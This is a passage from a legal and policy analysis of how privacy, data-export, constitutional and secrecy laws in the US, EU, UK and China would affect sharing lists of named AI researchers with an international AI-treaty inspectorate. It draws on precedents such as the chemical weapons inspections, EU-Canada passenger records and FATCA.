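If the Commerce Department collected the list and the State Department sent it to the inspectorate, the *Privacy Act of 1974* would apply both when Commerce gave the list to State and when State sent it on. The Act covers records about a person, including employment history, that a federal agency looks up by name or number. An agency may not disclose such a record to anyone, even another agency, without the person's written consent, unless one of 12 exceptions applies. According to the Justice Department's *Overview of the Privacy Act of 1974*, giving someone access to a record can count as disclosing it, so view-only access would not avoid the Act. The agencies also could not safely rely on the fact that the researchers' names already appear on published papers, because courts disagree about whether releasing public information is a disclosure.

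The Privacy Act protects only US citizens and permanent residents, as AISP's *A Privacy Act Primer* (2025) confirms. It does not cover researchers on temporary work visas, and a San Francisco developer may well employ many of them.

For everyone else, the exception that matters is *routine use*, which lets an agency disclose a record outside the agency for a purpose compatible with the one for which it collected the record (APDU 2026). In *Ames v. Department of Homeland Security* (2017, available on FindLaw), a federal appeals court required both that the purpose be compatible and that the disclosure fall within a notice the agency has published. An agency that collected the names to verify the agreement would easily meet the first requirement, and it could meet the second by publishing a notice that named the inspectorate as a recipient.

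That is convenient for the government but protects researchers rather weakly. The published wording limits what an agency can do under this exception, but the World Privacy Forum's *From the Filing Cabinet to the Cloud* concludes that the compatibility standard has not effectively limited disclosures. Researchers who feared the list would reach immigration officials would want Congress to explicitly ban other uses of it.

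Wage records are much harder to open. Inspectors would want to compare the list with the annual wage statements that employers file for each employee, which both the tax and social security authorities use. Federal tax law makes this information confidential, allows only the disclosures listed in the tax code, and makes unauthorised disclosure a crime. The code allows exchanges with foreign governments under tax treaties, but it has no exception for verifying an AI agreement, so Congress would have to add one. This is the clearest prohibition in the San Francisco example, but it applies to the government's files, not the developer's own payroll.

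### The rule on bulk sensitive data

A 2025 Justice Department rule looks more threatening, because it is meant to keep Americans' data away from China and other adversaries. The rule, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), took effect on 8 April that year. The department's *Data Security* page describes the restrictions as "effectively export controls". As of July 2026, eCFR's *Determination of Countries of Concern* listed China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela.

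The Justice Department's *Access To U.S. Sensitive Personal Data And Government-Related Data* (2025) covers access by the governments of countries of concern and by *covered persons*. These include companies that are based in a country of concern or at least half owned by one, foreign employees of such companies or governments, and foreigners who live mainly in such a country. The rule applies only if the access comes through one of four kinds of deal. It bans data brokerage, which means selling or licensing data or a similar commercial transaction. It generally allows vendor, employment and investment agreements if the American party follows set security requirements.

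Finally, the data must usually exceed a threshold within 12 months:

| Type of data | Threshold | What the San Francisco developer might hold on its 500 researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Human genomic data | More than 100 people | Nothing |
| Other large-scale biological data, such as protein profiles | More than 1,000 people | Nothing |
| Biometric identifiers | More than 1,000 people | Fingerprints or face scans for opening doors |
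| Precise location | More than 1,000 devices | Nothing in the list, but monitoring "whereabouts" could produce it |
| Health data | More than 10,000 people | Reasons for sick leave |
| Financial data | More than 10,000 people | Bank details |
| Linked identifiers, such as a name with a Social Security number | More than 100,000 people | Payroll entries |

So 500 names would not trigger the rule. The four-column list probably contains no sensitive personal data, because the rule excludes names and birth dates that are linked only to each other or to similar contact details. A national declaration would pass the 10,000 threshold if it included bank details or health information and covered tens of thousands of people, which Scher considers a reasonable overall figure. Replacing the names with codes would not help, since the thresholds also apply to pseudonymised and encrypted data.

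Even a very large declaration would probably fall outside the rule, because nobody would be buying the data. In one of the rule's examples, an American scientist shares bulk biological data on Americans with a co-author in a country of concern. This is not data brokerage because no money or other benefit changes hands, and an unpaid treaty declaration seems even less commercial.

No threshold applies to sensitive personal data that someone markets as relating to current or recent government employees or contractors. In one of the rule's examples, a plain list of home addresses becomes sensitive because the seller describes the residents as active-duty military officers. A declaration isn't marketing, but negotiators would still be wise to leave out any column showing who does defence work.

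Two exemptions remove most of the remaining doubt. One covers the official business of the US government, including any authorised activity of a federal agency, so it would cover the State Department sending the list. The other covers transactions that federal law requires or authorises, or that take place under an international agreement to which the United States is a party. The rule's examples of such agreements include ones with China on customs, criminal investigations, taxation and science. The examples are not exhaustive, so the Justice Department would not have to amend the rule to cover an AI agreement. A non-binding understanding might not qualify as an international agreement, but a federal agency that sent the list could still rely on the first exemption.

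The rule also does not compel a developer to disclose the names. The Justice Department's FAQ, *Data Security Program* (2025), says that the rule generally does not address transfers between Americans and does not require companies to submit personal data to the government. A separate 2024 statute restricts data transfers to foreign adversaries, but it applies only to third-party data brokers, not to an employer disclosing its own staff records.

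Enforcement has been weak in any case. Licata (2026), in *Closing the Front Door*, describes the programme as largely inactive since the department published its guidance in April 2025, and notes that the administration requested no money for it for 2027. Licata, who helped run the programme, wants Congress to put it into statute. If Congress did so, any change to the treaty exemption would matter more to an AI agreement than a change to the thresholds.

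### Chinese inspectors

An international inspectorate would presumably employ Chinese nationals, but nationality alone does not make someone a covered person. If the inspectorate is based in Vienna, a Chinese inspector who lives there and works only for the inspectorate is not covered unless the Attorney General designates her individually. She is covered if she is on loan from a Chinese ministry that still employs her. During a visit to San Francisco, she would count as a US person unless designated, although the rule forbids arranging such a visit to evade its restrictions. If the inspectorate were based in Shanghai, it would itself be a covered person.

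These distinctions would matter only if a disclosure were commercial and outside both exemptions, and usually only if it were also large. Permanent contracts are still better than secondments because they also reduce the more practical worry that an inspector will report to her home ministry.

The *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* set an American precedent for dealing with that worry by letting the president reject individual inspectors. The president must give great weight to any risk to national security or the economy, and need not defend the decision in court. An FBI agent also accompanies every inspection team. A similar power in an AI statute would let a president accept the agreement and then turn away every Chinese inspector, and China would surely do the same to American inspectors.

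### The Fourth Amendment

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government, and a treaty cannot override it. The amendment would have little effect on the declaration itself, because courts have long allowed agencies to demand business records if Congress has given them the authority, the demand is reasonably specific, and the records are relevant.

Inspecting a payroll on the spot is more difficult. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a city rule that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand, because it gave the hotels no chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. Like a guest register, a payroll is a list of names that a business keeps about other people. The Court recognises an exception for closely regulated industries, but in *Patel* it counted only four: selling liquor, dealing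 in firearms, mining and running a car junkyard. Frontier AI might join them if Congress regulated it heavily enough for long enough, but inspectors could not rely on the exception at the start.

This right mostly protects the developer. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), a case about bank records, the Court held that people generally have no Fourth Amendment claim over information that a business holds about them. The Court made an exception for detailed phone-location history in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). A researcher would therefore have a weak constitutional case against inspection of her payroll entry and a much stronger one against monitoring of her "whereabouts", which MIRI's draft treaty proposes.

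### How Congress handled chemical inspectors

Congress faced the same constitutional limit when it let Chemical Weapons Convention inspectors into private American plants. Under the 1998 Act, the government first asks the owner for consent, which the owner may refuse "for any reason or no reason". If the owner refuses, the next step depends on the kind of inspection.

For a routine inspection, the government applies for an administrative warrant, which requires no evidence of wrongdoing. A judge must promptly issue the warrant if the government shows, among other things, that the convention is in force, that the plant has to report under the Act, and that inspectors chose it by the agreed procedure. This kind of warrant would work well for checking the San Francisco list every year.

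The US government needs a criminal warrant based on probable cause for a challenge inspection, which one state requests because it suspects another of cheating. Suppose China alleges that the San Francisco developer is hiding 40 researchers. If the company refuses consent, the US government must give a judge evidence of a violation, and that evidence may have come from intelligence sources that China will not reveal. The legal test is therefore hardest to meet when inspectors most need access. Negotiators could reduce the problem by making routine checks broad and frequent, so that fewer suspicions would require a challenge inspection.

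A more specific provision would cause trouble if Congress copied the Act for an AI treaty. It bars inspections from extending to personnel data, financial data or research data "unless required by the Convention", and a payroll consists almost entirely of personnel and financial data. The legislative notes published by govinfo show that the only amendment to this section, in 2001, changed a different subsection. Chemical inspectors can do most of their job without seeing who works at a plant, but inspectors checking a named list need that information, so an AI treaty would have to explicitly require access to payroll records.

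The 1998 Act exempts confidential business information from the Freedom of Information Act, under which anyone may request federal records. Officials who knowingly leak such information face up to five years in prison, and Congress extended this penalty to the convention's inspectors. But an employee's name is not obviously business information. The ordinary exemption for personnel files would probably protect names, though it requires weighing privacy against the public's interest in disclosure. Because the list would be so attractive to spies, Congress would do better to exempt the names outright.

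Other parts of the confidentiality section are less reassuring, because they let congressional committees obtain the information by written request and require agencies to share it for the enforcement of "this Act or any other law". The same wording in an AI statute could allow a verification list to be used for tax or immigration enforcement. It would also conflict with the single-purpose rule that Europe would expect in the treaty.

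The Act provides more protection when it comes to compensation. It lets people sue the United States for wrongs that international inspectors commit on American soil under the convention, and the government cannot plead sovereign immunity. If a San Francisco researcher had the same right and an inspector leaked her entry on the list, she could recover damages at home, much as the EDPB suggests for a French researcher.

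### The missing power to compel

The federal government already makes employers keep most of the information inspectors want. Every American employer must complete Form I-9 for each new employee to show that the person may work in the country. The form records the employee's name, birth date and first day of work, which are three of the list's four columns, and federal officials can demand the forms on three business days' notice. But Congress has restricted the forms' use to enforcing immigration law and a few related criminal laws, so an inspectorate cannot use that power to check a list.

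The Defense Production Act comes closer, because it allows the president to require reports from companies and inspect their records to assess the defence industry. The Biden administration invoked it in a 2023 order to make AI developers report on their most powerful models, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Act needs periodic renewal by Congress, and using it to collect names for a foreign-staffed inspectorate would invite a lawsuit over whether that served national defence. It might support a one-off survey, but it is poorly suited to quarterly declarations.

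The main obstacle in the United States is therefore the lack of a legal power to compel developers to disclose their lists. Apart from the confidentiality of tax records, privacy and data-export laws either do not restrict the San Francisco list or contain an exception that a properly authorised declaration could use. A developer could volunteer its list at moderate legal risk, but developers with something to hide would be the least likely to do so.

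The 1998 Act shows what the missing statute would look like. It requires regulations that make companies keep records and report the minimum information inspectors need. Its original text sets fines of up to $5,000 for a reporting violation and $25,000 a day for obstructing an inspection, with up to a year in prison for knowing violations. These fines are too small to deter a frontier developer, so an AI statute would need larger ones or would have to rely on the threat of prison. The Act also bars the government from making companies waive their constitutional rights to win federal contracts, so the government can't obtain their consent that way.

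Congress passed the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act in October 1998, eighteen months after the United States ratified the convention, and inspections of private American plants did not begin until 2000. An AI agreement could suffer the same delay unless Congress passed the implementing statute before ratification. Until the statute passed, the San Francisco developer could lawfully decline to name anyone, and China would have a good excuse for keeping the Beijing payroll closed to inspectors.

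## Do national-security exemptions lift the barrier?

National-security exemptions lift only part of the barrier, and mostly for governments rather than employers. French officials might argue that data protection law does not apply to a treaty to prevent an AI catastrophe, because the treaty is a security matter. That argument could work for names that a French security agency gathers itself, but it fails for the Paris developer's payroll. A government can also use the same argument to withhold a list, which would hinder verification.

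### How far the EU exemption reaches

Under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". The GDPR reflects this in Article 2(2)(a), which says the regulation does not apply to the use of personal data in activities outside the scope of EU law. Recital 16, part of the regulation's preamble, gives national security as an example of such an activity.

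The Court of Justice reads the exclusion narrowly, as in *Österreichische Datenschutzbehörde v WK* (2024). An Austrian parliamentary committee was investigating whether politicians had influenced the country's counterterrorism office. One witness, who said he was an undercover police investigator, asked for anonymity, but parliament published his full name on its website. The president of the lower house and the Czech government argued that scrutiny of a security body is itself a security activity. The Court held that the exclusion covers only what state authorities do to safeguard national security, or in an activity of the same category, and that the committee's work did not appear to qualify. Even an authority whose main job is national security must follow the GDPR in its other activities.

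Whether a French ministry's declaration would qualify is uncertain. In *La Quadrature du Net and Others*, a 2020 judgment, the Court defined national security as including the prevention of activities that could seriously destabilise a country's basic structures or directly threaten its population. Unrestrained AI development might well fit that description. But the declaration's immediate purpose is to show other governments that France has kept a promise, which looks more like the Austrian committee's work than like counterterrorism. The social-insurance body has an even weaker claim, since it keeps its files to pay benefits.

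Another exclusion, in Article 2(2)(b), covers what member states do under the EU's common foreign and security policy. The EU already uses that policy to support disarmament bodies. If the EU adopted a decision under the policy to carry out the AI agreement, the ministry could argue that its declaration fell outside the GDPR. That argument would be harder to make if France had joined the agreement on its own.

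If either exclusion applied, the ministry would need neither a legal basis nor a transfer ground under the GDPR. The EDPB's checklist for treaties would also not apply, because the guidelines containing it do not cover transfers for defence and state security.

### Why the employer stays inside

The Court distinguished between states and companies in two judgments of October 2020. *Privacy International* concerned British powers to make telecoms companies hand communications data to the intelligence agencies. *La Quadrature du Net* concerned French and Belgian laws that made communications companies keep records of their customers' calls and internet use. Nine governments, including France's and Britain's, argued in the second case that EU law could not apply because the laws' purpose was national security.

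The Court rejected that argument. A law that makes a company store personal data, or give the authorities access to it, necessarily requires the company to process that data. The company's processing is not an activity of the state, even if the state ordered it for security reasons. But where a state acts directly and imposes no such duty on companies, national law mainly governs how the data is protected.

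Both judgments interpret a directive on electronic communications, and an AI developer is not a telecoms company. But the Court added that its interpretation was consistent with the scope of the GDPR, and its reasoning depends on who handles the data, not on the industry. Applying that reasoning to a staff list would extend it only slightly, though no court has yet done so.

Lawyers for the French government would have one good precedent, a 2006 ruling, but the Court declined to follow it in 2020. The 2006 ruling held that European airlines' transfers of passenger records to the US authorities fell outside the data protection directive then in force, because governments had set up the transfers for public security. Much like a treaty list, those transfers involved private companies, named people and a foreign recipient. The Court did not follow the ruling in 2020 because the old directive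 had excluded security-related processing whoever carried it out, whereas the GDPR's exclusion for crime and public security covers only "competent authorities".

### Two ways to compile the Paris list

In the first version of the Paris case, a French law makes the developer report its 500 researchers. In the second, a security agency compiles the list from its own sources, such as published papers and intelligence files. The table applies the Court's distinction to both.

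| Step | The employer must report | A security agency compiles the list |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering the names | The GDPR applies to the developer | Probably outside the GDPR |
| Opening social-insurance files | The GDPR probably applies to the social-insurance body | The same |
| Sending the list to the inspectorate | Outside the GDPR only if the ministry is safeguarding national security | Probably outside the GDPR, if that is the agency's purpose |

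The second version avoids most EU law but produces a poor list. The agency would miss researchers who do not publish, and it would probably struggle to learn start dates. If it ordered the developer to fill the gaps, the GDPR would again apply to the developer's part of the work. Other governments would also have little reason to trust a list written by a French intelligence service, so they would want inspectors to compare it with the developer's payroll records, which the exemption does not cover.

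The agency would still have to follow French privacy law if the GDPR did not apply, because France's data protection statute has a separate title on files that concern state security and defence.

### What Article 23 can loosen

Even if a parliament cannot exempt the developer from the GDPR, it can relax some of the developer's duties. Article 23 allows a law to restrict people's rights, and the matching duties of controllers, when this is necessary and proportionate to protect national security, defence or certain other interests. A restriction can cover notice, access, correction and objection, but it cannot remove the need for a legal basis, the special rules on data about health and union membership, or the transfer rules. France would therefore still need its reporting law and its treaty clauses.

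In *WK*, the Court accepted that such a law can justify disclosing personal data to others without the person's consent, but there has to be a law. Nothing in the file showed that the Austrian parliament had such a law in mind when it published the investigator's name, or that it had claimed at the time that security required publication. A French ministry therefore could not send the list first and find a security reason afterwards.

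The EDPB's *Guidelines 10/2020 on restrictions under Article 23 GDPR* (2021) rule out any restriction that suspends all data-protection rights, even for only one controller or one kind of processing. A clause stating that researchers have no rights over the AI register would therefore fail. The law must also be clear enough for people to foresee when a restriction applies, and it must explain how the restriction serves its aim. A restriction need not have an end date if the reason for it is permanent.

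The guidelines also let people exercise a right through an independent regulator, which could suit a confidential list. A Paris researcher who suspected a mistake in her entry could ask the CNIL to check it. The CNIL could get it corrected without telling her what inspectors had asked about her colleagues.

Proportionality is easier to show for a short list than for the mass surveillance at issue in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020). In that case, the Court ruled out laws that make internet companies retain everyone's personal data indiscriminately, but it allowed retention that targets people by objective criteria. The Court also held that keeping a communications user's name and contact details is not, in principle, a serious interference, because they reveal little about the person's private life. Both points support a list limited to people in defined jobs. A researcher on the list would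 reply that her name and role together reveal whom a foreign intelligence service should approach, while an ordinary phone subscriber's details do not.

### The European Convention on Human Rights

When a national-security exemption takes a state's activities outside EU law, the state is still bound by the European Convention on Human Rights, as the EU Court of Justice noted in 2020. The Convention, which has its own court in Strasbourg, contains no general exclusion for national security. Article 8 protects private life and allows interference only if it is "in accordance with the law" and necessary in a democratic society for certain aims, which include national security.

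Storing information about someone can interfere with their right to private life, even if nobody uses it. In *Amann v. Switzerland* (2000), the Swiss authorities had intercepted a call from someone at the Soviet embassy in Bern who wanted to order a hair-removal device from a businessman, and had opened a security card on the businessman. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation because Swiss law did not state clearly enough when officials could create and keep such cards.

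A French agency that compiled the AI list in secret, under a vague power to protect the nation, would risk the same result. The Strasbourg court usually gives governments considerable latitude in judging what national security requires, so it would probably uphold a clear statute with some independent supervision. A researcher would normally have to go through the French courts before applying to Strasbourg, and the list might be several years out of date by the time she won.

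### Britain's wider exemption

British law goes further, because its exemption can cover a private employer. Section 26 of the Data Protection Act 2018, in *PART 2 General processing* (2018), lifts certain provisions where "required" for national security or defence. These include the transfer rules, people's rights over their data, most of the data protection principles and many of the regulator's powers. A London developer that met this test could send names to an inspectorate without a transfer ground, but it would still need a legal basis for the disclosure.

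*National security and defence exemption*, guidance from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, interprets "required" as reasonably necessary and rejects blanket use of the exemption. The developer must show that obeying the particular rule would create a real possibility of harm to national security, not just that the data serve a security purpose. In one of the ICO's examples, a company that suspects customers of making bombs reports them to MI5 and need not tell the customers. But the existence of an openly negotiated treaty list is no secret, so telling researchers they are on it would seldom harm anyone's security. The developer would have a better case for setting aside a transfer rule that stopped Britain from carrying out a security treaty.

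A cabinet minister or senior law officer can sign a certificate that counts as conclusive evidence that national security requires the exemption. Under section 27 of the same Part, the certificate may describe the data in general terms and apply to future data, so one certificate could cover every quarterly list. Anyone directly affected can appeal to a tribunal, which can quash the certificate only if the minister lacked reasonable grounds for signing it. Since September 2025, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has preserved people's right to complain to the regulator even where the exemption applies, but the exemption can still remove the powers the regulator would need to act on a complaint.

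### The right to refuse

These exemptions free a government from certain duties, but none of them obliges anyone to disclose anything. Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union even allows a member state to withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. That article limits duties under the EU's own treaties, so it would not excuse a breach of an AI agreement, but French officials would be familiar with the principle.

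Suppose France declares 500 researchers in June and 470 in September, explaining that the other 30 now do work it cannot discuss. Inspectors cannot tell whether the 30 have joined a legitimate defence project or a banned one. The courts would be little help, since they hear complaints from people whose data officials have used or disclosed, and a researcher is unlikely to sue because France withheld her name from inspectors.

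### State secrets in China and the United States

Secrecy law gives governments stronger grounds for refusal than data protection exemptions do. China's revised Law on Guarding State Secrets, in force since 1 May 2024, covers matters that affect national security and interests, including those in science and technology. Only authorised bodies can classify information, so the Beijing developer could not classify its own payroll, but a ministry with that authority could classify the national list.

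The revision also requires state bodies and other organisations to tighten their control of data that become a state secret when combined. This resembles the concern about important data, but the penalties are heavier. Under Article 111 of China's Criminal Law, supplying state secrets to organisations or people outside the country normally carries five to ten years in prison, and in especially serious cases life. Unlike the blocking provisions, Article 111 covers overseas organisations in general, so a personnel manager would have much less room to argue that the inspectorate fell outside it.

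In the United States, Executive Order 13526 of 2009 allows officials to classify information only if the government owns, controls or produced it, or someone else produced it for the government. Most of the San Francisco developer's payroll fails that test, though entries that reveal who works on a secret government contract could pass. The order also allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified facts if together they reveal something new that meets the standard for classification. A list of every frontier researcher might therefore qualify once a federal agency had assembled it, even though each developer's own list did not.

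Both governments could lawfully share secrets with an inspectorate, since each has procedures for authorising disclosure abroad. But each decides for itself what is secret, and each can cite the other's secrecy to justify its own.

### The exclusion in the American nuclear protocol

The United States has written such a right of refusal into an inspection agreement. Its Additional Protocol with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, entered into force in January 2009. The protocol gives inspectors more information and wider access than ordinary nuclear safeguards. But Article 1 lets the United States refuse to apply the protocol where doing so would give the agency access to activities "with direct national security significance", or to places and information associated with them. The United States decides what qualifies, and at places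 it does not exclude, it can use *managed access*, which lets inspectors visit while their hosts shield sensitive items.

The model protocol for countries without nuclear weapons offers managed access but no national-security exclusion. The United States could obtain one because the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises it as a nuclear-weapon state. Inspectors do not need to prove that the country has no weapons programme, so an unseen weapons laboratory does not defeat the purpose of their work.

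An AI agreement that limited everyone's frontier development would have no equivalent justification for a national-security exclusion. Military projects would be among the most likely places for a violation, and the exclusion would remove their researchers from the list. American negotiators would probably still ask for it, because they could cite the nuclear protocol and the Senate's approval of it. China would then want the same exclusion. A treaty can limit refusals without banning them, but if it copied the American wording unchanged, the declared list would be complete only for civilian work.

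### The danger to the people named

Governments have reasons besides hiding violations to keep researchers' names secret. Israel killed Iranian nuclear scientists in a twelve-day war that began on 13 June 2025. The Israeli military named eleven of the scientists it had killed, and media reports bring the total to almost 20, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War*. Many of their family members also died.

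Other counts differ, partly because sources disagree about who qualifies as a nuclear scientist. An Iranian diplomat counted 16. A summary of a Telegraph report by Swan and Nuki (2025), *Iran Sends Surviving Nuclear Scientists into Hiding*, puts the figure at more than 30 researchers. The newspaper also described an Israeli list of about 100 surviving scientists and, according to Iran International, saw more than 15 of the names. An Iranian official told the newspaper that most of the survivors had left their homes and university posts.

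In July 2025, Iran's consul general in India, Hassan Mohseni Fard, alleged that IAEA staff had made the killings of nuclear scientists possible through systematic leaks and by supplying addresses (Singh, 2025, *Iran Slams IAEA For Role In Nuke Scientists' Deaths*). Other Iranian accusations concern nuclear sites. Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, claimed that only the agency had information about the location of the first site struck, according to Iran International. In September 2026, Iran again alleged that breaches of confidentiality at the agency had helped saboteurs attack nuclear facilities, according to *Iran warns IAEA confidentiality breaches enabled nuclear sabotage* (2026), published by Iran's state news agency, IRNA.

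In June 2025, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, faced a related charge that a critical agency report had cleared the way for the attack. He replied that the report could hardly be a basis for military action, which was a political decision, but this does not answer the allegation about addresses.

Israel targeted individual scientists and knew where to find them, but public evidence does not establish that the IAEA told it where. Nuclear inspectors mainly track material and facilities, and have no obvious need for a scientist's home address. Iran's courts also pointed to another source. In August 2025 Iran executed Roozbeh Vadi, a former nuclear scientist accused of giving Israel information that helped it target colleagues, according to The Annapurna Express' *Iran sends its top nuclear scientists into hiding*. An Iranian espionage conviction is weak evidence, and Israel could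 have had several sources. But Iran's execution of someone over a similar leak makes it hard to treat the IAEA as the proven source.

International bodies have sometimes published scientists' names. In 2007 a UN Security Council sanctions resolution listed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh and Fereydoon Abbasi, two senior figures in Iran's nuclear programme. Fakhrizadeh was assassinated in 2020, in an attack that Iran attributes to Israel. Abbasi survived a bombing in 2010 and died in the June 2025 attacks. Israel presumably knew of both men without the UN's help, so the resolution probably made little difference to their fate.

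An official AI list could make more difference, because a foreign service can already collect many researchers' names from published papers but would have to guess who had left, who had moved to a sensitive project and who had never published. A government-certified list, updated every quarter, would remove most of that guesswork. Both sides face this danger. After the war, Iran published documents that it said identified 189 Israeli nuclear and military experts, as Ynetnews reported in *Iran publishes alleged leak of Israeli nuclear sites, experts and secret files*.

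The danger to the people listed is the best argument for secrecy, and it has legal weight in Europe. The European Court of Human Rights requires a state to take reasonable steps to protect an identified person when it knows, or should know, of a real and immediate risk to that person's life. A Paris researcher with evidence of a specific threat could therefore ask France to keep her entry out of the declaration. A general fear of foreign spies probably would not be enough.

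The danger is a strong reason to omit home addresses and whereabouts, which inspectors do not need for a payroll check, and to keep the names from the public and other member governments. It is a weaker reason to hide the names from the inspectorate, unless the inspectorate leaks. Even a suspected leak could stop inspections. Iran's parliament voted to suspend cooperation with the IAEA the day after the ceasefire, and the law took effect a week later, before anyone had established how Israel found the scientists.

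## What have European courts and regulators demanded of agreements that send named records abroad?

European courts and regulators have sometimes accepted agreements that send the records of everyone in a large group abroad, but they have insisted on precisely defined data fields, limits on storage and sharing, and independent supervision. No court has considered a list of AI researchers, so a judge reviewing the Paris list would have to rely on precedents from other areas. The closest concern airline passengers, bank customers with American citizenship, and elite athletes.

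### Airline passengers and Opinion 1/15

Airlines keep a record of each booking, including names, itinerary, contact details and payment information. Canada wants these records to look for terrorists and serious criminals before a flight lands. In 2014, the EU and Canada signed an agreement on transferring them, but before consenting, the European Parliament asked the Court of Justice of the European Union to review it. In Opinion 1/15, issued on 26 July 2017, the Court replied that the EU could not conclude the agreement as drafted. This was the first time the Court had ruled on whether a draft international agreement was compatible with the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, according to its *Press Release No 84/17* (2017).

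The Court accepted the agreement's broadest feature, the transfer of every passenger's record, because Canada was trying to find dangerous people its authorities did not yet know about. It could not do that if airlines sent only the records of known suspects. This reasoning helps an AI treaty, which would also require naming many people who have done nothing wrong.

The Court's objections, which the EDPS's *Opinion 15/2024* (2024) also goes through (the EDPS is the European Data Protection Supervisor), were mostly about what Canada could do with the records:

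- **Data fields.** Three headings were too vague. One began with "General information", which could have covered almost anything.
- **Sensitive data.** Sending data on matters such as health, religion or union membership needed a solid justification other than fighting terrorism and serious crime, and there was none.
- **Retention.** Five years was acceptable in itself, but Canada could not keep everyone's records after they had left the country. It could keep those of passengers who, on objective evidence, might still present a risk.
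- **Later use.** Once Canada had let a passenger in, using her record again required new circumstances and, except in urgent cases, prior approval from a court or independent body.
- **Onward disclosure.** Canada could pass records only to countries with an equivalent EU agreement or a relevant Commission decision.
- **Notice.** Canada had to tell passengers individually if it used their records after the border check or disclosed them.
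- **Supervision.** The draft seemed to allow oversight by a body that took instructions from a superior. The Court wanted full independence.

The Court also required reliable and non-discriminatory criteria for automated screening. In *Ligue des droits humains*, a 2022 judgment on the EU's own passenger-record directive, it ruled out self-learning AI that changes its criteria without human review. An inspectorate that used machine learning to flag suspicious payroll entries could face the same objection.

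### How the replacement agreement responds

The EU and Canada signed a new text in October 2024. The *Agreement between Canada and the European Union* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) bans the use of sensitive data and requires Canada to delete any it receives. Canada must mask passengers' identities within 30 days, and after two years officials need permission from the head of the responsible authority, or a senior deputy, to unmask them. The agreement keeps the five-year limit but requires Canada to review it every two years. It also adopts the Court's rules on prior approval, individual notice and independent oversight.

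The EDPS concluded that the text contained the necessary safeguards, but some of its wording is looser than the Court's. Canada may keep a departed passenger's record if objective elements suggest that the data "might make an effective contribution" to the agreement's purposes. This is easier to show than a possible danger from the passenger. The EDPS warned against letting this become bulk retention. If there is a serious and imminent threat, Canada may also share records with a country that has neither an equivalent agreement nor a Commission decision, provided that country promises in writing to protect the records.

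AI negotiators could borrow two of its clauses. Article 5 deems Canada's protection adequate as long as Canada complies, and deems airlines that send records under the agreement to have met the EU's transfer rules. A similar clause would spare the French ministry a separate argument about its transfer ground. Under Article 26, a suspension takes effect only 120 days after notice, and Canada must go on protecting the records it already has. With that much warning, France could not suddenly stop declaring names in the middle of an inspection. (The preamble states that the agreement is not a precedent for other arrangements, but a treaty can copy a good clause anyway.)

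Negotiations on a long-term EU-Canada agreement on passenger name records (PNR) began in 2010. *Council Concluded EU-Canada PNR Agreement* (Wahl, 2025) reports that the European Parliament did not consent until 12 March 2025 and that the Council concluded the agreement on 14 April. Canada's government presented it to the House of Commons that September (openparliament.ca, 2025). The EU's legal database still gives no date of entry into force.

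Similar agreements with Iceland and Switzerland took effect sooner, on 1 December 2026, according to *New EU passenger data rules for Iceland and Switzerland* (Nandkeolyar, 2026). Before then, some European airlines believed they had no legal authority to give Iceland the records, as *Iceland Extends Airport Booking Data Collection* (Teige, 2026) notes. A cautious employer in Paris would probably believe the same about an inspector's request.

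If the EU joined an AI agreement, the Parliament, the Council, the Commission or any member state could send the draft to the Court, and an adverse opinion would block the agreement until the negotiators changed it. If France joined on its own, the Court would more likely review the list years later, after a researcher complained. Belgium now faces a case of this kind over the bank data it sends abroad.

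### Bank accounts and the US tax authority

The Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), a 2010 US law, imposes a 30% tax on certain payments from the United States to foreign banks that do not identify their American customers. Under a 2014 agreement, Belgian banks report these customers to the Belgian finance ministry, which sends the data to the US tax authority. The Paris list would follow a similar route, from a company to its own government and then abroad. Many of the people reported are "accidental Americans", who hold US citizenship but have no real ties to the country. An association of them complained to the Belgian Data Protection Authority.

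In May 2023 the regulator found the transfers unlawful and prohibited them. According to The Brussels Times' *Belgium ordered to stop 'illegal' sharing of 'Accidental Americans' tax data*, it mainly objected that they were disproportionate, because they covered nearly all Belgian-Americans when most posed no risk of tax evasion. That December the Market Court, part of the Brussels Court of Appeal, annulled the decision. Freshfields' *Belgian DPA's new FATCA ruling adds pressure on EU-US data transfers* says the decision was inadequately reasoned, while a summary published by Mishcon de Reya, another law firm, says the wrong body within the regulator had decided the case. The court did not declare the transfers lawful in either account.

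A panel of the regulator with a different membership reached the same result on 24 April 2025. It found breaches of the rules on proportionality, transparency and international transfers, and gave the ministry a year to comply, according to Freshfields. The agreement also lacked clear objectives, and Belgium sent more data than it needed to combat tax fraud, according to RegFollower, a trade news site. The Belgian state appealed again, and in December 2025 the Market Court referred 13 questions to the Court of Justice, according to the Belgian Data Protection Authority's *FATCA* (2025). In November 2026 the case was still pending and banks were still reporting, according to *FATCA in Europe* by Greenback, a tax firm for Americans abroad.

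Several of the questions, which appear in *Case C-804/25, Autorité de protection des données* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), matter directly to an AI list:

- May a state automatically send the details of a whole group, without first selecting the people who pose a risk and without a time limit on storage?
- Must the safeguards be in the treaty itself, or can the national law that implements it supply them? If national law is enough, the French parliament could repair a thin treaty.
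- Can notice from the bank count as notice from the ministry? If so, one letter from the Paris developer might cover both.
- Does it matter whether the other country sends comparable data back? Belgium's agreement is vulnerable on this point, but an AI agreement would be stronger because China and the United States would file lists too.

Other courts have ruled more favorably on FATCA. France's highest administrative court rejected a challenge in January 2024, and a Dutch court let transfers continue in July 2025, according to Greenback. The French ruling is encouraging for the Paris list, but French judges would have to follow the Court of Justice if it disagreed.

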